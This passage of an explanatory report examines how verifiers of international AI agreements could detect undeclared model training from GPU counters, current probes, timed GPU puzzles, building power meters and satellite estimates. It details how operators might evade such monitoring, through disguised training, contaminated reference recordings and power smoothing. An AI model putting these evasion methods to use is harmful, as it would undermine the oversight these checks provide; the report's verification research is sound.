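The other 36 workloads were disguised training. In four of the families, the disguise gave the computer's main processor a lot of extra work, which raised the power used outside the GPU from its usual 68–80 W to 180–230 W. This increase was measurable at the plug but not with the GPU's counter. If the GPU reported 250 W, ordinary work should draw about 319 W at the plug, while these disguises would draw 430 to 480 W, a gap of roughly three to four times the typical error.

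The result depends on which runs define normal behaviour. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the formula to all 49 workloads, the factor rose to 1.50, the constant fell to 43 W and the typical error grew to 62 W. For a GPU reporting 250 W, the refitted formula predicts 418 W at the plug, and a reading of 430 to 480 W would look normal. A verifier therefore needs *reference recordings*, sensor data taken while only permitted work runs, and must be sure that nothing else was running at the time.

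It's unclear whether the method would work as well on a large server. Eight GPUs at 700 W each draw 5,600 W, and the extra 100 to 160 W in these tests would be 2–3% of that. Unless the additional work grew with the number of GPUs, its power draw could be smaller than the normal error in the GPUs' own power readings.

### Why an honest chip can disagree with a meter

NVIDIA's documentation gives the error of these power readings as 5 W, but the 5% error that Yang and colleagues found is 35 W for a chip drawing 700 W. They attribute this error to the small resistor that each board uses to sense current, because its exact resistance varies between boards.

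This error is fairly easy to handle, because each card's deviation follows an almost perfect straight line. A verifier could compare each card with a trusted meter once and correct later readings. Even without correction, random errors partly cancel out over many chips. If a thousand 700 W chips each had an independent error of about 35 W, the error in their total would be around 1.1 kW, or less than 0.2%. Errors in a shared direction would not cancel, but Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model or manufacturer among the cards they could connect to a meter.

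Timing causes larger errors. When Yang and colleagues ran ordinary programs once and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. They reduced this to about 5% by repeating each program, adding short delays and discarding the first readings. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), researchers have had to run their test programs for several orders of magnitude longer to get enough samples. A verifier cannot ask an operator to repeat its customers' work. A long, steady training run would give the sensor plenty of samples without repetition, but bursts of customer traffic are harder to measure.

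A power reading averaged over one second misses short events. One remedy is to use the running total of energy that newer NVIDIA chips keep. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the difference between two such totals as its main measure for this reason. The verifier must also check what a reading includes. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that an "instant" power reading supposedly for the GPU also rose with the CPU's activity.

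The biggest differences arise because the chip and the meter measure different things. In one run described in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a server used 210.9 kilojoules, while the working GPU's counter recorded 54.5. Seven idle GPUs, the CPU and the fans used the rest. The rises in power above idle were much closer, at 349 W at the wall and 270 W at the GPU. The job used the remaining 80 W or so in other parts of the server.

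Even an elaborate correction can leave a large error. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports an attempt to predict a whole system's energy use during inference from GPU readings, with an average error between 28.5% and 44.2%, depending on the model. The cluster in the opening example drew a third more power than its declared work should need. If the verifier had based its expectation on GPU readings alone, an honest operator could easily have produced a gap that large.

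External meters add little error. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a calibrated meter attached to a server with four H100s. At its stated accuracy, the meter would be off by about 2 W on a 1,000 W load, while a GPU sensor with a 5% error would be off by 50 W. Even simple instruments can be independent of the computer they measure. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) used a camera to read the display of an ordinary plug meter, which can cost less than €10.

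### Tests for a machine that nobody trusts

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues propose timed puzzles for a verifier that trusts neither the server nor the GPU and has no probe on the power cable. If the chip is busy with other work, its answer should arrive late.

They tested four kinds of task:

- **A search puzzle.** The GPU tries random inputs until one has a hash below a set value. Many parts of the chip can search at once.
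- **A chain of calculations.** Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This uses the same specialised circuits as most AI work, and the verifier can check the answer cheaply.
- **A memory test.** The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a calculation that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room, the answer takes longer.

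The search puzzle is the slowest to give a clear result because the time to find each answer depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of n puzzles has a typical relative error of 1/√n. It takes about 100 puzzles to measure the average time to within 10%. The chain's solving time is more predictable because it always has the same number of steps.

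The memory test gave the clearest signal. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory instead of the GPU's. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the resulting delay was detectable. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed other work, since it ran only at random moments up to two minutes apart. But on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, it would leave just 20 for the operator's declared work, so it suits chips that are supposed to be idle or running a small model.

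Monfared and colleagues describe these signals as indicators, not proof. They ran the tests alongside inference and did not try to distinguish inference from training. They set no alarm thresholds and measured no false alarm rates. They also propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, which could show that a response came from the right model of GPU, but not from which individual chip. It therefore could not reveal that an operator had used an undeclared chip of the same model.

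### Large clusters, adaptation and other manufacturers

The largest of these experiments used eight GPUs in one server, whereas a leading AI company may train a model on tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, and they expect large runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to exchange so much data. The probe's result is harder to extend to large runs, because each chip may update only a small share of the weights, which could shorten the dip, and waiting for data from other chips could add more dips.

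In both classifier studies, the researchers who built the detector also invented the disguises. Leaving one disguise out of the training data is a fair way to test the detector against new ones, but a determined operator could invent one less similar to the rest. Rahman and Tajdari tested only changes made through a standard AI software library, and each new round of disguises had some success against their previous classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp do not claim to have tested their detector comprehensively. A verifier would not need to predict disguises if it compared readings with recordings of permitted work, as in the chip registry design.

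Both classifiers have also been tried only on NVIDIA chips. Accelerators from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have different memory systems and power supplies, so a weight update may leave a different trace, and their counters may have other errors. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) compares on-chip, off-chip and whole-server sensors on AMD's MI250X and MI300 accelerators, and is by its own account among the first studies to do so on those systems. It was designed to measure energy use and did not involve an operator trying to mislead anyone.

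## A laboratory test of declared work against recorded current

The classifiers built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp are designed to detect signs of training. A verifier that has a declaration can ask the narrower question of whether the chip's current looks like the declared work. Kimpson's preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, released on 24 November 2026, appears to come closest so far to testing a declaration directly. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried this with a sensor outside the chip.

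The method follows the suggestion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors record permitted work on the operator's own chips. The method should be harder to evade than a classifier that detects training, because hidden work has to resemble one of a few particular programs rather than just look unlike training.

### How the check works

Kimpson clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and took about 200,000 samples a second, for a total of 23.4 hours over several days. The AI programs all used the same 168-million-parameter language model, which is tiny by today's standards. The imagined declaration covered reading prompts, writing answers, and sitting idle. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include answer writing. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and programs unrelated to AI.

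The check has four steps:

1. Divide the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 figures for each one. The figures describe how the current varies and ignore how large it is.
2. Fit a model to windows of declared work only. Kimpson used an *isolation forest*, a set of 500 decision trees that split the windows at random until each stands alone. A window unlike the others needs fewer splits to separate, and so gets a higher score.
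3. Score separate recordings of declared work, and set the threshold so that 95% of their windows fall at or below it.
4. Score a new window every second. An alarm starts when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row that do not.

Statisticians call this a *one-class* method because the model learns only from examples it should accept. Step 3 needs separate recordings because a model usually gives lower scores to windows it has learned from. The recordings used in step 2 (the fitting data) and step 3 (the threshold data) together make up the reference recording.

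About one in twenty of the threshold windows exceed the threshold, and the three-in-five rule keeps isolated flags from becoming alarms. But successive windows share four of their five seconds, so one odd moment can push several of them over the threshold, which makes the rule less protective than it might seem.

### Results with a complete reference

When the reference covered all the declared work, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, under each of the five disguises.

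On a separate test day, Kimpson ran 192 bursts of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, during declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. New alarms began a median of 3.0 seconds after the training started. For 47 bursts, an alarm was already on at the start, probably because the alarm for the previous burst hadn't ended yet. The monitor detected all 188 bursts at every setting Kimpson tried, with thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles and alarm rules from two in three to five in five.

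These are very good results, but they don't show how well the check would work against an operator who had studied it. None of the disguises was designed with this monitor in mind, and all 188 bursts used the same disguise. The five disguises also didn't include the one that most reduced detection in the earlier studies. The 99.9% figure comes from recordings that Kimpson had while developing the check, whereas the bursts and the false alarm rates come from the test day.

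The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It occurred during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip spent the other 28 minutes or so writing answers, with no false alarms. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). With t = 0.475, this chance falls to 5% when λ is about 6.3, so the true rate while writing answers could be as high as six an hour. At that rate, a verifier watching thousands of chips could not investigate every alarm. The test day included no prompt reading, so the false alarm rate for that work on new recordings is unknown.

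Declared and hidden work also scored close together. Scores for declared work ran from 0.39 to 0.68, and scores for training and non-AI programs from 0.66 to 0.71. The lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629. That threshold came from one short recording of answer writing and one of an idle chip, and Kimpson estimates that other recordings of the same kind could have put it between 0.545 and 0.641.

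A classifier trained on labelled recordings of the same chip did almost as well. It caught every window under four of the disguises, but only 76% in the worst run of the fifth, and it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of answer writing. Kimpson also rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings, and these were much less dependable on the new recordings. The version that had learned from disguised training caught the best-hidden run but labelled all prompt reading as training. The version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed the best-hidden run completely. Differences in the equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's rebuilt classifier reached 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with the 97% they had reported. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which error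 to expect.

### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on the reference recording, which can be wrong even if nobody cheats. For example, inspectors might record only one of the three kinds of work an operator declares. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete and found two very different kinds of failure.

In a *loud* failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of both the fitting data and the threshold data, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. When the reference contained only answer writing, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. It still flagged hidden training, but an alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 bursts, so the alarms gave little useful information. The verifier can at least see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

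In a *silent* failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. A small change to the previous case caused one. Kimpson again fitted the model to answer writing alone, but this time included idle recordings in the threshold data. The fitting data contained no idle recordings, so the model gave idle windows very high scores. These windows made up half of the threshold data, so the 95th percentile fell among them and the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below that. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm during the declared work, much as a working monitor would.

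The higher threshold also hid the other gap in the reference. Prompt reading was still missing from the fitting data, but the monitor went from flagging 100% of it to flagging none. A verifier that relied on obvious failures to find missing work would not have found this gap.

An operator can also cause a silent failure on purpose by running undeclared work while the verifier records the reference. If that work gets into the threshold data, it raises the threshold, and even a small amount can be enough to cause the failure. If it gets into the fitting data, the model treats it as normal. In Kimpson's tests, both kinds of contamination made the monitor miss some or all hidden training, and neither caused extra alarms on declared work.

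| Reference recording | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 bursts caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from both parts | Flagged, but usually with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle time in the threshold data only, prompt reading in neither part | All 188 bursts missed | No alarms | Silent |
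| Undeclared training in either part | Some or all missed | No extra alarms | Silent |

Contaminated references cause the same trouble in other fields. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied a method that compares each new item with a reference set, such as a bank's record of legitimate payments. If k of the n reference items have scores at least as high as the new item's, the method calculates

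p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

and flags the item if p is small. Suppose there are 99 reference items, all legitimate, and a fraudulent payment scores higher than any of them. Then p is 1/100, and a rule that flags anything up to 5% catches it. If five of the 99 were really unnoticed frauds with even higher scores, p would be 6/100 and the payment would pass.

Bashari and colleagues proved that such contamination normally lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. A monitor that raises unusually few alarms could therefore be a warning sign. Their proof assumes that the unwanted items tend to score higher than the legitimate ones and that nobody chose them to defeat the method, which an operator could do.

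### Obtaining a reference recording

Kimpson's reference recordings were honest ones, made by the researcher who ran the chip. A real verifier has to record on the operator's chip, where the operator controls the software, and needs a way to be sure that nothing undeclared is running during the recording.

One way is to have inspectors with access to the code witness the recording. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they might have to live on site for a while with little contact with home, so that they can't pass on what they learn. It also says that they may struggle to confirm that the chip is running the code they are reading. To protect its secrets, the operator could run the declared model on harmless data during the recording, since questions about sport should produce much the same readings as questions about cybersecurity. This similarity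 is plausible but hasn't been tested with Kimpson's probe, and the energy measurements on the A100 showed that data values can have a large effect on power. Kimpson's 25 figures may be less sensitive to this effect because they leave out the size of the current.

Nuclear arms inspectors face a similar problem. They can confirm that a container holds a warhead by comparing its radiation with a stored template, but they first need to know that the template came from a real warhead. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the inspector choose the reference warhead, perhaps straight from a missile. The host country keeps the template secret but gives the inspector its hash, so the inspector can detect a later swap. A verifier of AI computing could borrow both ideas by choosing at short notice which chips to record and when,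 and by keeping a hash of any recording that must stay on the operator's site. The paper also reports that no inspection system of this kind has yet satisfied inspectors that its hardware, software and template are genuine.

The recording should also cover several days. Kimpson's full reference did, and the model flagged only 5 of 850 windows of answer writing in it. In a rougher trial by Kimpson, a reference built from about four minutes of one day's recording flagged 29% of answer writing from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run.

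Readings from an idle chip were less steady, with 0.1% of windows flagged on one day and 9% on the next. This may be partly because the recorder had no filter against very fast fluctuations, which then show up falsely as slower ones. An idle chip draws so little current that these false signals could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real ones. *ShadowScope* (2025), which proposes another way to check GPU computations from physical signals, describes existing comparisons with a trusted "golden model" as fragile and highly sensitive to interference. A busy data centre would have far more interference than a laboratory with one GPU.

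A verifier can look for gaps in the reference by recording extra declared work, keeping it out of the reference and running the monitor on it. Alarms would show that the reference is incomplete, but a raised threshold could mask them. To avoid the masking that occurred in Kimpson's test, the verifier could include in the fitting data every kind of work that appears in the threshold data.

Bashari and colleagues suggest checking the highest-scoring reference items by hand for contamination and removing only those found to be contaminated. Deleting all the highest-scoring items would also remove legitimate ones and cause more false alarms. For a recording of current, the check would mean asking the operator for logs and code from the most unusual moments. It would not help much if the fitting data included the undeclared work, because the model would then give that work ordinary scores.

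Kimpson's declaration covered one small model, and a single monitor accepted all three kinds of work. A company that serves dozens of models under changing demand would have far more to declare and record. Nobody has measured how quickly the recording work would grow or whether the margin would remain.

### What attestation could add during the recording

No published experiment has combined a one-class check with attestation, so the points below are inferences from how each method works.

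During the reference recording, an attestation could give inspectors evidence about the code that they would find hard to confirm themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that safety tests of AI models could use a trusted execution environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The same arrangement could apply while the probe records. If the approved code could only serve the declared model, the operator would find it much harder to run training at the same time.

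Using attestation while recording a reference would be easier than using it to monitor a chip for months. The recording might take a few hours on each of several days, and inspectors could be in the room and send challenges every few minutes. The probe would then cover the long periods in between. Later attestations could show whether the firmware or drivers had changed. If they had, the verifier would know to record a new reference before treating an alarm as suspicious.

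The usual weaknesses of attestation would remain. A report forged with a stolen key would be especially harmful during the recording, because the verifier would accept a contaminated reference and its checks would be compromised for as long as it used that reference. The security features might also change the chip's current, for example because encrypting data takes extra work, so the chip should run in the same mode during the recording as it will afterwards.

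### Testing the monitor with known training

A monitor that can't detect undeclared work may raise as few alarms as a working one, so the verifier has to test it. In a *positive control*, the verifier runs a known example of undeclared work on the chip and checks whether the monitor raises an alarm. Kimpson used ordinary training as a control. The working monitor flagged 100% of the training windows, while the monitor blinded by idle recordings flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the problem.

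However, a verifier that tests a monitor only with ordinary training may wrongly conclude that it works. When Kimpson added a little training to the data used to set the monitor's threshold, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden run but still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. The added training had raised the threshold above the hidden run's scores, but it was still below most of the scores of ordinary training.

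Kimpson therefore recommends controls that match the declared work's current as closely as the feared hidden work would. This brings back some of the guesswork that the one-class method was supposed to remove. The monitor needs no examples of disguised training, but the verifier has to prepare some to test it, and an operator may think of a better disguise. The verifier also needs to know exactly what is running during a control, because other unusual work on the chip could set off the alarm and make a monitor that can't detect the control appear to pass.

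### What an alarm means

An alarm from this monitor means that the chip's current did not look like the declared work, but it doesn't show that the chip was training a model. On the test day, the monitor was correctly in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran non-AI programs, which nobody had declared. A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, since training and non-AI programs had similar scores. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed the steps of training but threw away each update, so that the model never changed.

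The innocent explanations include a mistake in the declaration, an urgent software fix and ordinary false alarms. Similarly, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follow up unusual findings at nuclear sites before drawing any conclusion. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that "might result from" a diversion of nuclear material, and recognizes that a discrepancy in an operator's records can have an innocent cause. For AI chips, a sensible response would be to review the code, which would show whether the operator had broken the agreement or the reference needed updating.

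A working monitor can also miss a false declaration. Kimpson's monitor accepts anything that resembles any of the three declared activities, so it would probably not raise an alarm if an operator declared a chip idle overnight but used it to answer questions.

The check would be harder still if the declaration included some training, as it might under an agreement that banned only the largest runs. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a one-class model fitted to the power readings of a GPU training Llama language models. Readings from training Qwen models, a different family, were close to this reference, while readings from inference and from training an image-recognition model were further away. This would help a verifier confirm that a chip declared as training is training. It also suggests that a forbidden training run might match a reference that includes a permitted one.

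## Simulations and measurements at the level of a whole data centre

A verifier could put one meter on the cable that feeds the building instead of a probe on every chip, which would leave only one instrument to guard. A building meter is far too slow to record the details that a chip-level probe picks up, but it would still record the total power and any slow, regular changes in power that the chips share.

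In their October 2026 preprint *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also derived the bound on hidden computation, tried to detect that rhythm. All their detection rates come from simulated power readings because they had no recordings from a real site.

### A power cycle of about one second

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip works on its own share of the data and then waits while they all exchange results. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and much less while they wait. In a large training run, this cycle repeats about once a second. No chip can start the next cycle until the slowest has finished, so the chips stay synchronized.

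This makes the cycle visible in a whole building's power draw. If the power of N chips varies by the same amount at the same moment, the total varies by N times that amount. If the chips vary independently, their rises and falls partly cancel, and the total varies by only about √N times the variation of one chip. For example, if 10,000 chips each swing by 300 W, the total swings by 3 MW if they swing together but only by about 30 kW if they swing independently.

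When a data centre is serving customers, its power draw normally varies irregularly, without such a rhythm. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

The frequency of the training cycle drifts, because anything that delays one chip delays the whole run. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to several hours. A test for a steady frequency would therefore miss many real runs.

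The simulation builds on a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which was developed to study the stability of electricity grids. In this model, training runs at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz), and the chips spend 55–80% of each cycle calculating. Kimpson and colleagues added the drift. Each simulated site had one main job that accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight small training jobs in the background. The tracker had to determine whether each site's main job was training or inference.

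### Following a drifting frequency

The researchers borrowed their method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, which also involve searching for a faint tone whose pitch wanders. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, they measured how strongly the power varied in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a band is

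L = ln(strength in this band / median strength of all the bands)

A training cycle should give one band a high contrast in every piece, though not always the same band. The tracker therefore looks for a path that passes through one band per piece, and gives each path the score

V = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of bands moved) / 36

A band ten times as strong as the median adds about 2.3 to the sum, and each move to a neighbouring band subtracts 1. The tracker can therefore follow a strong signal as it drifts, but jumping between random peaks adds little to the sum. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without checking them all, because at each piece it keeps only the best path to each band.

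The tracker reports training if the best path scores above a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that 1% of simulated inference recordings exceeded it. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected every training run at low and moderate drift, and 96% at the highest drift they tried. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when there was no drift, but only 23% when the frequency typically strayed by 0.4 Hz.

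### The slowest meter that would work

In the simulation, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Averaging matters because it flattens fast changes. If a meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of a cycle of frequency f that remains is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz cycle over half a second leaves 64% of its swing, while averaging over a full second leaves none. Detection fell from 94% to 32% between those two settings.

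Two readings a second is the minimum only for a simple meter without a filter. At that rate, cycles faster than 1 Hz appear falsely as slower ones, which the tracker finds. Meters that filter out fast changes to prevent these false signals would need about 3.4 readings a second.

These requirements are modest, but a data centre's existing instruments may not meet them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The power supplies in its racks average their readings over one second, and Meta logs the results every few seconds. A verifier who received only those logs would have to install a faster meter to use the tracker.

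### Disguised training over a full day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false alarm rate per window would produce about three alarms a day even if the site's operator were honest. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one decision about the whole run.

They calculated p for each window by comparing the window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from honest sites, as in the earlier example of fraudulent payments. A small p means that few honest windows scored as high. The verifier keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 / (2√p) after each window. A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with a p of 1 halves it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. If the windows of an honest site are independent of one another, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches.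 Simulating 2,000 honest days produced three alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

The researchers first tried eight disguises at 46 settings in total, and the tracker caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of those settings. One disguise, at its most extreme setting, evaded the tracker much more often, and a variant of it did so even more often. The table gives the results for both.

| | Most effective disguise | Second most effective |
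|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows in which training went undetected | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computing needed to train an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

Watching for longer would not have caught most of the remaining 13% of runs, because their windows were too similar to honest ones for the total to grow.

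As with the disguises in the laboratory tests, the extra computing would add to the hidden work that could be detected through compute accounting. However, the overhead figures come from training a 30-million-parameter model on one GPU. Retuning the training for the most effective disguise reduced its overhead to 81%, and nobody knows what the overhead would be for a leading model.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

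The tracker recognises a regular power cycle, whatever causes it. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

- a program that performs every step of training but throws away the updates
- a program that calculates the updates but never applies them
- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work
- a power controller that switches regularly between two levels
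- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular bursts

In tests, three classifiers used more features of each recording than the tracker does, and each one labelled at least 97% of every load's recordings as training. A faster meter or a better algorithm would not solve this problem completely, because two programs that produce the same power trace will always get the same result.

Some of these causes are ordinary, such as a card's own power management, which the researchers found produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a real A100. The cycles of separate cards should partly cancel at a large site, but batch jobs such as testing a model on thousands of questions could keep many cards synchronised. Gravitational-wave astronomers have a similar problem with their instruments and keep a list of known false signals. A verifier could make such a list for each site, but would then be less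 likely to notice training at the listed frequencies.

The tracker would also respond to training that an agreement permits. It cannot identify which run caused the signal or measure how large that run is.

### Training swings at working sites

Public measurements are scarce. Ko and Zhu could compare their model with real traces only qualitatively. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes one real training trace, but also notes that data are scarce.

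The published evidence supports the basic idea. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents power readings from a large training job on H100s. The strongest variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and the paper reports that a single data centre's total power can swing by tens of megawatts.

The swings may be larger than in the simulation, which assumed that power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a fall of about 80% for an H100. However, Choukse and colleagues found that the cycle can last tens of seconds in some jobs. The tracker searches only down to 0.3 Hz, or a cycle of about three seconds, so it would miss the main rhythm of such a job. The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by analysing longer pieces of the recording.

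### Power smoothing and batteries

Operators have good reason to remove these swings, because swings that repeat at the wrong frequency can make turbine shafts or long transmission lines resonate, so that the oscillations grow. In January 2019, a fault at a generating unit in Florida sent swings of about 200 MW into the grid. Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce bigger ones.

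Electricity companies may therefore limit a site's power swings. Choukse and colleagues give an example in which the limit applies from 0.1 to 20 Hz, which includes the tracker's whole search range. An honest operator might have to suppress the signal that the verifier wants to measure.

There are several ways to do this:

- **Software** gives the chips extra calculations during quiet moments. On a large training cluster at Meta, Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%.
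- **Chip features** limit how fast power can change or how low it can fall. NVIDIA offers such controls on the GB200.
- **Equipment in the rack**, such as batteries, absorbs the swings before they reach the building's supply. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads changes lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more.

Power smoothing seems to be the biggest weakness in the case for a building meter. The simulated disguises that worked best raised the cost of training to roughly double or more, while smoothing at Meta reduced speed by less than 3%. The simulation assumed that power reached the meter unchanged. When Kimpson and colleagues added equipment that removed half of the swing near the training frequency, detection fell by no more than two percentage points. It fell to between 45% and 63% when the equipment removed at least 90% of the swing near the middle of the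 range. They did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely.

Smoothing that satisfies an electricity company might still leave a ripple that is too weak to endanger a turbine but strong enough for the tracker, which looks for small differences between frequencies. Nobody appears to have run the tracker on a recording from a smoothed site, and such a test would be very useful.

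If the smoothing comes from batteries, the verifier can put its meter between the batteries and the chips. It could also measure the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. For batteries inside the racks, either meter would have to be close to the chips, so the verifier could no longer rely on a single meter for the building. Moving the meter would not help if software or the chips do the smoothing, because that kind of smoothing changes the power the chips draw.

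Software smoothing also complicates compute accounting. At Meta, the extra calculations could draw nearly 800 W per GPU by themselves. An operator could therefore use much more power than its declared jobs need without hiding anything, or could attribute a hidden job's power use to smoothing. The verifier would need to know when smoothing was on and how much energy it used.

### Counting chips by their power

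Even if the rhythm is gone, the meter still gives the total power, from which a verifier can estimate how many chips are working. If P is the site's power, a is the power per accelerator (including its share of the server), and k is an overhead factor for cooling and other equipment, the number of accelerators is

N = P / (a × k)

As an illustration, take 10,000 accelerators that each draw 1.4 kW, with an overhead factor of 1.2. The site draws

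10,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.2 = 16.8 MW

A 5% uncertainty in this figure is 0.84 MW, enough to power 500 accelerators. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, the same percentage would be enough to power 5,000, which is within the scale of use that Baker and colleagues want a verifier to detect.

Small changes in the assumptions also matter. The table shows how many accelerators a reading of 16.8 MW would imply.

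| Power per accelerator | Overhead factor | Accelerators implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kW | 1.2 | 10,000 |
| 1.4 kW | 1.25 | 9,600 |
| 1.4 kW | 1.4 | 8,600 |
| 1.3 kW | 1.2 | 10,800 |

The Meta site provides a rough check on these values. Ardestani and colleagues allowed 49.2 kW for each rack of 36 GPUs, or about 1.37 kW per GPU. Dividing the site's full 150 MW by 83,000 GPUs gives about 1.8 kW each, so everything outside the racks adds roughly a third. This is more than the factor of 1.2 used in the example, partly because it includes network equipment and supporting servers. These are planning figures, and actual consumption varies.

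Weather causes some of the variation. Meta set aside about a tenth of the power at each main switchboard for cooling and other mechanical equipment, but on summer days the cooling sometimes needed more than planned. A verifier could correct for this by metering the cooling separately.

The operator's power limit has a larger effect. The GB200 can use up to 1,200 W, but Meta planned for a limit of 960 W because the chips do more work per watt when they run slightly slower. Meta calculated that 150 MW could supply about 74,000 GPUs at the higher limit or 86,000 at the lower one. A verifier who wrongly assumed the higher limit would undercount by about 12,000 GPUs.

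Meters within one site can disagree too. The power supplies in Meta's racks consistently read higher than an oscilloscope and the sensors on the electrical panels. Ardestani and colleagues attribute this to different ways of averaging and to a safety margin against overloading the circuits. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which closely matches the panel sensors. A verifier without the panel sensors could have mistaken the higher readings for power drawn by hidden chips.

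Idle chips are another problem because they draw little power. A meter can show the minimum number of chips in use, but not whether others are present. Under Malaysia's plan, a low reading could simply mean that the imported GPUs were idle.

### Estimating a site's power from outside

A verifier without access to a site can estimate its power from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, and large AI sites usually have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research organisation counts the cooling units and estimates each one's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. The power available to the computers is then

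computer power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

Other estimates are less exact. In principle, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW of computer power for the whole site, so a factor of 1.4 either way would give a range of about 170 to 330 MW.

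Using several sources helps when estimating a building's power. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI collected six estimates based on evidence such as company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and at first calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for one building.

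Heat can also be observed directly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but mainly to see whether a site is operating and what equipment it has. Cooling units indicate how much power a site can use, but not its actual use on a particular day.

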